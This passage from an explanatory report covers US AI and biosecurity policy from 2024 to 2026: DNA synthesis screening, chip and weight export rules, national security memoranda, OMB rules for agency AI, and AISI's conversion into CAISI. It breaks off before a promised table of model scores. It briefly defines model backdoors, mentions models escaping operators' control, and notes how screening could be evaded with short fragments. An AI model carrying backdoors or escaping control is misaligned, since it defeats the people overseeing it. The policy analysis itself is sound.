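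OSTP's replacement finally appeared on 5 November 2026 as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

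- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence) with software that NIST has verified
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will run adversarial tests on suppliers and their software. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027.

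On paper, the new rules on synthetic DNA are much stricter than Biden's framework. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article, relays favourable but qualified reactions gathered by Science magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Independent verification is a larger change than the duty to use approved suppliers, which the article describes as the first of its kind. That description is only partly right, because the 2024 framework already restricted where grant recipients could buy.

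Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 bases from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that scientists can make dangerous pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. Both also noted that the policy applies only to federally funded researchers, and only in the United States. Hopkins is more optimistic about other countries and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

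Private laboratories are the most obvious gap, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. Many suppliers may screen every customer rather than run two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and extend the screening requirement to all suppliers. NIST's work also depends on available funds, and Endy doubted the agency would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

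### Exports of chips and model weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in Biden's last week in office. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Trump's revocation of EO 14110 did not affect it. The rule divided countries into three groups. A small group of close allies faced few limits. Most other countries faced caps on the number of advanced chips they could buy. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says they could raise those caps through strong security standards or an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

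The part closest to AI safety was a new requirement that developers get a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but the rule would have legally required them to keep the weights out of certain countries.

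Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and that the country groups had insulted friendly governments by giving them second-class status. On the same day, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Commerce issued guidance against diverting advanced chips and against dealing in China's own advanced chips. So the administration still wanted export controls, but aimed at China and smuggling rather than at most of the world.

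Commerce did not complete the rescission. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026, found that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". Commerce agreed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process. The department had published two versions of its announcement, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

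Commerce argued that its announcement was a first step and therefore not final, and that an agency may choose how to use its enforcement powers. GAO accepted the first argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement, because that order was complete and applied to everyone. It answered the second by distinguishing between choosing priorities and setting aside a whole rule. In an earlier case, the Education Department had delayed penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, but the borrowers still owed the money. Commerce, by contrast, had effectively removed the duty to obtain a licence. Its own statement that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" also weakened its case.

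GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress before the policy could take effect. The finding has had little visible effect, since GAO cannot make Commerce enforce the rule and the Congressional Review Act largely keeps such disputes out of court. Congress could vote to cancel the policy, but Trump could veto the resolution.

The rule's unresolved status still creates a risk for exporters. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised companies to assess their exposure because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. A later administration could in theory pursue a company for shipments made while Commerce was not enforcing the rule, though the company would have a strong defence because it relied on Commerce's announcement.

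Repeal should have been fairly easy, because the export control statute exempts such rules from the usual public comment requirement. Agreeing on a replacement seems to have been harder. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the regulatory agenda, which shows that Commerce planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a simpler one. Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that foreign governments might have had to invest in the United States under the draft. An official quoted in BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) said that the rule was only ever a draft and that all discussions were preliminary. No replacement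 is known to have followed.

### The national security memorandum and its companion framework

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, fulfilling a promise in EO 14110. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Its two main purposes were to speed up the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies and to protect the country from dangerous uses of the technology. It therefore gave civilian departments instructions too, including one that made AISI the main contact for voluntary testing (Biden, 2024).

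A companion framework set limits on agencies' own use of AI. It prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons or tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. For other high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep trained people in charge of it. Senior officials could waive some of these safeguards.

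Before the inauguration, LawAI, a research institute, pointed out that national security policy usually changes less between administrations than other policy. That seemed right for a while, because the memorandum stayed in place for fifteen months after the deadline for the review Trump ordered.

President Trump formally replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The latter phrase does not name the companion framework, but it is hard to see what else it would mean. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers, but did not identify the provisions responsible.

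In NSPM-11, Trump instructed agencies to adopt advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable, and that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. He barred agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and made commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. These limits are much less specific than Biden's list. For example, the ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, and the unclassified text does not repeat the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions.

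Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a more detailed policy for AI in national security systems, update the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and issue a classified annex. The new policy had to follow the safeguards for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate. But he rescinded the old guidance immediately, so agencies had no common set of detailed AI safeguards until the new policy was ready. They still had to obey existing law and their own departments' rules.

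EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz gave a more mixed assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* and considered what Congress should do next. EPIC's complaint is fair for the period before the new policy, since general promises are hard to check without procedures. How much protection the agencies permanently lost depends on the later rules, some of which are classified.

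The new memorandum also ended the formal assignment that AISI's successor, the civilian testing body, had under NSM-25. It covers the testing of systems that security agencies use but does not mention the body, and its list of recipients omits the Commerce Department. Trump had, however, signed a separate order on voluntary access to models three days earlier.

### The Homeland Security board and its guidance

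In EO 14110, Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. The department announced 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with civil rights leaders and public officials.

That month the department also published voluntary safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, which covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in a system's design or operation. In November 2024, after the election, it issued a second voluntary document, written with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators were to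 monitor how the models performed in use.

On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. The decision was not specifically about AI. Critics objected mainly because it also emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

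The AI board lost its members on the same day that Trump revoked the order behind it. The statute under which the department created the board also ends such committees after two years unless the secretary extends them in writing. The department is not known to have extended the board, and if it did not, the board ceased to exist in about April 2026.

The two guidance documents could remain useful without the board, and the department does not appear to have formally withdrawn them. But AI systems have changed a great deal since 2024, and voluntary guidance gradually loses its value if nobody updates it. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave the department the different task of setting up a centre where infrastructure operators could share information about AI security threats. Such a centre could warn operators about attacks, but it would not replace advice on what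 developers should test before they sell a model to a power company.

### Status in December 2026

| Measure | What the Trump administration did | How it ended or changed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports, September 2024 | Revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025; issued no final rule | Lapse through inaction | No federal reporting duty under the proposal; no known notice of withdrawal |
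| Framework for DNA synthesis screening, April 2024 | Ordered a revision or replacement on 5 May 2025; issued NSTM-6 on 5 November 2026 | Formal replacement, fifteen months late | New policy in force in stages until October 2027; federally funded buyers only |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Announced rescission and stopped enforcement on 13 May 2025; withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026 | Non-enforcement without formal repeal | Still legally in effect when GAO ruled in May 2026; no known repeal or replacement since |
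| NSM-25, October 2024 | Issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 | Formal repeal and replacement | Revoked |
| Companion framework on prohibited and high-impact uses | Rescinded guidance associated with NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 | Formal repeal, though not by name | Revoked; successor policy due by 3 September 2026 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Ended all memberships on 20 January 2025 | Dismissal of members, then apparent expiry | Inactive; legal existence probably ended in about April 2026 |
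| Homeland Security guidance for infrastructure, April and November 2024 | No known formal action | Neglect | Voluntary and apparently never withdrawn |

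## Rules for the government's own use of AI, rewritten in April 2025

Federal agencies use AI to detect fraud, identify people by their faces and help decide who receives benefits. OMB, the White House budget office, sets the rules for these uses. It replaced Biden's rules on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in EO 14179, but kept more of them than Trump's attacks on Biden's AI policy had suggested.

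Biden's rules were in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, also requires OMB to issue such guidance. Trump set principles for agencies' use of AI in a December 2020 executive order, and M-25-21 relies on that order instead of the Biden order that M-24-10 relied on.

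The law journal article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures officials can act on. They bind agencies but give the public no rights, so a person cannot use either memorandum to sue an agency for skipping a test. Neither covers national security systems, and both exempt intelligence agencies from the minimum safeguards.

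### What OMB kept and what it changed

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency must have one | Every agency must have one |
| Governance board at large agencies | Deputy secretary chairs; at least two meetings a year | Deputy secretary chairs; no minimum number of meetings |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year, with details of risks to rights and safety | Every year; OMB sets the details separately |
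| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two categories: rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category: high-impact |
| Testing before use | Realistic tests; no use unless they show benefits and sufficient control of risks | Tests and a plan to reduce risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data | Purpose, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs; an official signs to accept the risk |
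| Independent review | A separate step | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Continuous, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions the AI may not make without extra oversight | Agency provides oversight suitable for the use |
| Discrimination | Tests for significant gaps in performance between demographic groups | Assessment of effects on civil rights; monitoring for possible violations of law |
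| Notice to people affected | When they use the service and after an adverse decision | No general requirement |
| Choice of a human alternative | Where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Appeals | Human reconsideration where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Public consultation | Agency must consult affected communities | Agency must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
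| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

Merging the two categories had a limited effect because M-24-10 already applied one set of safeguards to both. It added others for rights-impacting uses, such as those on discrimination and appeals. Under M-25-21 all high-impact uses follow a single list, so the right to appeal formally extends to some decisions that Biden's OMB would have treated only as safety matters. The new definition of high-impact AI no longer mentions harm to the climate or environment.

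M-25-21 also makes a less obvious change to which systems fall into the category. Both memoranda define it by whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision, and both list purposes that officials should presume to qualify. Biden's M-24-10 applied that presumption if the AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome, whereas Trump's M-25-21 applies it only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. A system that gives a caseworker one score among many might therefore have been presumed to qualify under the earlier memorandum but not under the current one.

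OMB also shortened the list of presumed purposes, removing election integrity, emotion detection, tenant screening and child custody decisions. An agency must still apply the safeguards if such a use meets the general definition, but if it decides the use does not, it doesn't have to explain why in writing.

Chief AI officers kept their posts, but their duties changed somewhat. Under M-24-10, only the officer could decide that a listed use did not need the safeguards, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make that decision and notify the officer, who gives it to OMB on request. The memorandum is not entirely consistent on this point, because a table at the end lists a duty to report such decisions to OMB directly. A fact sheet from the White House (2025) described the officers as advocates for AI rather than overseers of bureaucracy, although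 they must also reduce the risks of higher-impact uses.

The people affected by agency decisions lost the most. M-25-21 still provides for human review, but an appeal is much less useful to someone who does not know that AI was involved. Other laws often require an agency to explain why it denied a claim, but not necessarily to disclose that a model recommended the denial.

The 2025 rules narrowed the provisions on discrimination. An agency must still describe any data on legally protected groups, such as race or age, and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. But the rules dropped a test from Biden's OMB, which had told agencies to look for differences in accuracy between groups even where those differences were legal. Without that test, an agency may not discover that a system makes twice as many mistakes about older applicants until those applicants complain.

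M-25-21 is stronger than its predecessor in a few places. An agency must compare the AI with its existing process, estimate the costs and savings, and have a specific official sign to accept the risk, so investigators will know whom to ask if something goes wrong. It also keeps the instruction to stop using a system that does not comply.

### How the rules would apply to benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants a model to read disability claims and recommend whether to approve them, with a caseworker making the final decision. Both memoranda list eligibility for benefits among the presumed purposes. If the caseworker relies mainly on the recommendation, the agency would have to take the following steps under M-24-10:

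1. List the system in its public inventory and describe it in plain language.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the risks, and the quality of the data, and consult claimants or groups that represent them.
3. Test the model in conditions close to real claims work, check its accuracy for different demographic groups, and reduce harmful disparities.
4. Have an office that did not build the system review the documents and test results.
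5. Train caseworkers and specify which decisions the model may not make without additional human oversight.
6. Tell claimants that the agency uses AI and, where practicable, let them choose a human process instead.
7. Notify claimants when use of the model results in a denial, tell them how to appeal, and provide timely human reconsideration where practicable.
8. Monitor for errors and discrimination, with a human review and fresh tests at least once a year.

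Under M-25-21 the agency would:

1. List the system in its inventory and record it as high-impact.
2. Test the model before use and prepare a plan to reduce the risks.
3. Write an impact assessment that compares the model with the existing process and covers data, costs, privacy and civil rights.
4. Add the comments of an independent reviewer inside the agency and obtain the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
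5. Train caseworkers and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give claimants timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Offer the public and the system's users a way to give feedback, where appropriate.
8. Monitor the model, conduct periodic human reviews where feasible, and stop using it if the agency cannot meet the requirements.

A careful agency could do nearly the same work under either list, but an agency in a hurry would have more latitude under M-25-21. This is particularly true if it argued that the caseworker judged the case independently and the model's advice was therefore not a principal basis for the decision. M-25-21 allows officials to classify a use as high-impact with or without human oversight, so the presence of a caseworker does not determine the classification. Officials would have to look at how often caseworkers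 depart from the recommendation, and neither memorandum gives a percentage.

The agency could also call the project a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" from the usual safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them and tracks the certification. OMB set no maximum number of claims or months. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. Biden's OMB had encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, but did not exempt those used on real cases.

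The rules for waivers hardly changed. Under both the Biden memorandum and its April 2025 replacement, a chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary unless law or government policy prevents it. The second ground for a waiver, which dates from the Biden memorandum, is vague enough to abuse.

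### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so the safeguards depend on what suppliers let them test and inspect. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) contained the Biden administration's rules for buying AI. According to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024), the rules had separate requirements for AI in general, for generative and biometric systems, and for systems that affected rights or safety.

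M-24-18 had little time to take effect. OMB dated it 24 September 2024, and the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) announced it on 3 October. Agencies had until 1 November to find existing contracts for rights- or safety-impacting systems and until 1 December to bring them into compliance. For other contracts, the rules applied only to solicitations, renewals and extensions from 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB replaced the memorandum.

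The new version, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), kept the main protections against dependence on one supplier, such as terms that let an agency move its data and models elsewhere. It also kept the exclusion for ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

For the disability model, the agency would tell bidders, when practicable, that the system was likely to be high-impact and which documents they would have to supply. It would test the competing products as far as practicable before choosing one. The contract would have to let the agency evaluate the model regularly on test data hidden from the supplier, which could otherwise train the model on the answers. The supplier would need the agency's explicit consent to train commercial AI on claimants' non-public information.

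In M-25-22, Trump's OMB added a policy of buying American AI where the law allows. It promised separate guides on generative and biometric systems instead of setting specific requirements for them. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals and extensions from that date. Unlike M-24-18, it set no separate deadline for amending older contracts for risky systems. Those systems still had to meet the requirements of M-25-21 by April 2026, even if an old contract did not require the supplier to help.

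The White House (2025) presented both new memoranda as a remedy for slow adoption of AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the delay largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Biden's safeguards for rights and safety can have caused little of this delay, which had built up over years, because they had been mandatory for only four months when OMB replaced them. Some of his requirements did take work, especially public consultation.

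### Ideological neutrality in purchased language models

Trump added another purchasing condition on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that a model should not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

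The order concerned a real problem, since developers shape a model's answers through training and hidden instructions. Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. But he named only one ideology as an example, so it is hard to see the order itself as neutral. There is also no agreed test of whether an answer about a disputed political question is unbiased.

OMB carried out the order through memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after its deadline. It told agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, information about the model or its data, and guidance for users. They must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some purchases, agencies can ask for more, such as evaluation results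 or details of how a supplier adjusted the model after its initial training.

This is largely a system of disclosure, and OMB discouraged agencies from demanding model weights. Documentation of a supplier's hidden instructions and test results could also help an agency find errors unrelated to ideology. But a supplier might become reluctant to correct a model's unfair treatment of a group because the correction could look ideological. M-25-21 still requires agencies to guard against unlawful discrimination, so an agency buying the disability model would have to explain that the supplier's work includes such corrections.

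Disputes over other terms in AI contracts became much more serious in 2026.

### Compliance and the evidence for it

The Biden administration had required agencies to apply its safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or waiver. M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document compliance with its own safeguards. They therefore had sixteen more months to bring into compliance the many existing systems that had missed the first deadline.

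The combined inventory of federal AI uses for 2024 eventually listed just over 2,100, and agencies classified about 350 of them as affecting rights or safety. GAO found that AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. These figures measure adoption and don't indicate how many of the 350 sensitive uses the agencies had tested properly.

The Department of Homeland Security's inventory for 2025 includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement described the app as high-impact and already deployed, but reported that it was still working on monitoring and had not finished an impact assessment. M-25-21 requires an agency to complete the assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and officers began using the app after OMB issued that rule. The department could point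 out that the deadline of 3 April 2026 had not yet arrived.

The case shows that the inventories can expose a possible violation, but it cannot establish how common violations are, and the public record under M-25-21 is poorly suited to measuring that. Agencies must document their safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB, but they do not have to publish impact assessments or test results. The Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually. M-25-21 also dropped M-24-10's requirement that agencies publish totals for many unlisted uses, including how many affected rights or safety.

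Even a complete count of waivers would not show whether agencies had applied the safeguards. An agency with no waivers might have applied every safeguard, or it might have decided that its systems were not high-impact or were only pilots. Agencies must publish summaries of their decisions to exclude listed uses from the high-impact category, so outsiders can check some of these choices, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish a list of pilots. A fall in the number of high-impact uses would be weak evidence of lower risk, because the presumption now covers fewer systems.

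Several early assessments stressed how much had survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traced agency inventories and risk-based rules to executive orders from Trump's first term. MeriTalk wrote that the new guidance largely pursued the same goals as the old. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the core requirements remained "on paper" but that "it remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

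The main reason for scepticism is staffing. M-25-21 requires agencies' governance boards to include experts in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and an independent reviewer must examine each high-impact system, but a reviewer without time or expertise can still sign the form. In March 2025, two weeks before OMB issued the memorandum, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs some of the government's most sensitive AI systems, moved to eliminate nearly all the staff of its civil rights office.

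Critics also fear that waivers will make the safeguards ineffective. The texts support this argument less than the one about staff, because Trump's OMB did not relax the grounds for a waiver. Agencies can avoid the rules more easily through the pilot exemption or the narrower presumption, neither of which requires them to claim that a safeguard obstructs their work. Agencies must still maintain much the same offices, inventories and internal reviews. The change is greater for the claimant in the disability example, who can still appeal but may never learn that a model recommended the denial.

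## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

No statute protected the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In February 2025 reporters thought the administration was about to remove its staff, but Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary that month, kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 he announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new list of tasks. AISI had already been doing some of them, and others served American industry and foreign policy more directly.

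### The director, the Paris summit and the staff cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn and that it left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Trump had not yet nominated a director for NIST.

Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance would lead the American delegation to the AI Action Summit, a meeting of around 100 countries in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Two officials from the White House science office would go with him, but the administration had cancelled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including AISI's representatives. Reuters cited three unnamed people, and the institute did not immediately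 comment. Because the cancellation covered two whole departments, it is weak evidence on its own of a decision against AISI. Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's attitude. He told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". After the summit, the British government also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, renaming it the AI Security Institute.

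On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 per cent of its workforce. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip manufacturing. The dismissals were aimed at probationary employees, who are new to their jobs and easier to dismiss. AISI had only about 30 employees, but most were probationary because the institute itself was new, as Axios (2025) explained the next day. Axios described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune called it "effectively done for anyway".

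The actual cuts were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, or about 2 per cent of its staff. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the chip offices. Axios did not say whether any of the other 31 worked at AISI, and there seems to be no separate figure for the institute. The institute probably lost few people in this round because testing models is technical work, but the count excludes anyone who resigned.

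The same month, Wired reported that NIST had written a new agreement for outside scientists who worked with AISI through its consortium. The report is available as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and it dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. It added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of EO 14179. These changes are narrower than an order to remove "AI safety" and "fairness" from the scientists' work, which is how people often describe them.

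NIST changed what it asked its partners for, which is likely to influence what they offer, but the reported text did not forbid anyone to study safety or fairness. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, described the changes in the same way and criticised them. She cited Wired for the new instruction, so her article does not independently confirm it.

### The mission announced in June 2025

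Lutnick made the change through a press statement, and CAISI stayed inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center and describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

Many of CAISI's tasks resembled AISI's. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, as AISI had done with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. The center would also write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and develop test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

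The additions mostly concerned other countries. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, measure how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. It would look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider take control or make the model misbehave when given a signal. It would also represent the United States abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. AISI had also worked with foreign institutes, but its purpose was to develop common tests and suggest safety improvements.

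Lutnick's June statement omits several things AISI was set up to do, including authenticating AI-generated content. In 2024 Elham Tabassi, AISI's chief technology officer, had described the job as creating "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trustworthiness", according to NIST. Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. He wrote instead of security, which usually means protection against deliberate attackers. Safety is broader and includes unintended harm, such as when a model escapes its operators' control or gives dangerous medical advice.

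Lutnick also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". Before the renaming, NIST had said that AISI's purpose included preparing the country for the next generation of models. The new wording could help a small office avoid speculative work. It could also lead the office to put off work on a danger until a model already has the capability, even though developing a good test often takes months. Loss of control is the subject most obviously at risk of neglect. Lutnick did not ask for work on it, although the phrase "such as" before the three risks he named allows it.

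His explanation was less clear than the list of tasks. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory the next day. The complaint about regulation also doesn't fit AISI, which never had the power to regulate anyone.

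### What the AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI and NIST

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in EO 14179. The plan lists recommended actions for agencies. It has less legal force than an executive order and could not provide money, but it gave CAISI assignments with the president's backing, which the center had lacked since January.

One of these is close to AISI's original job. The White House accepted that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks, and recommended that CAISI evaluate them in partnership with their developers. Other agencies would contribute their knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would also keep its national security tests up to date and help write guidance so that agencies could evaluate AI systems themselves. It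 would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods.

The plan also proposed a research programme on understanding how models reach their outputs, keeping AI systems under control, and making them harder to manipulate. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. This gave CAISI a supporting role in research relevant to loss of control, a subject that Lutnick had left out.

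The plan directed CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them, including how closely their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. This largely repeated the June statement's provisions on foreign systems, but the requirement to publish was new.

NIST's main assignment was to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The deletions would affect a requirement in the 2023 text on the diversity of teams that manage AI risk, and probably the mention of environmental damage as a possible harm. The 2024 companion guide on generative AI covers misinformation much more than the framework does. A company could still follow the framework's four functions after these deletions, because none of them depends on the deleted subjects.

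The 2020 Act also limits how far such a revision can go. It requires NIST to define the elements of trustworthy AI in the framework, including safety, fairness and bias, so NIST could stop mentioning climate change but would still have to address biased systems. NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework in 2025.

### The evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised the industry in January with strong performance at a low reported training cost. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI tested downloaded weights rather than the service DeepSeek sells. The results therefore don't reflect any filters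 DeepSeek might add on its own servers.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

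In December it published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released on 6 November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* compares the scores of both companies' models. The table shows some of these scores, as percentages of tasks solved. Like the two Chinese models, gpt-oss has weights that anyone can download.

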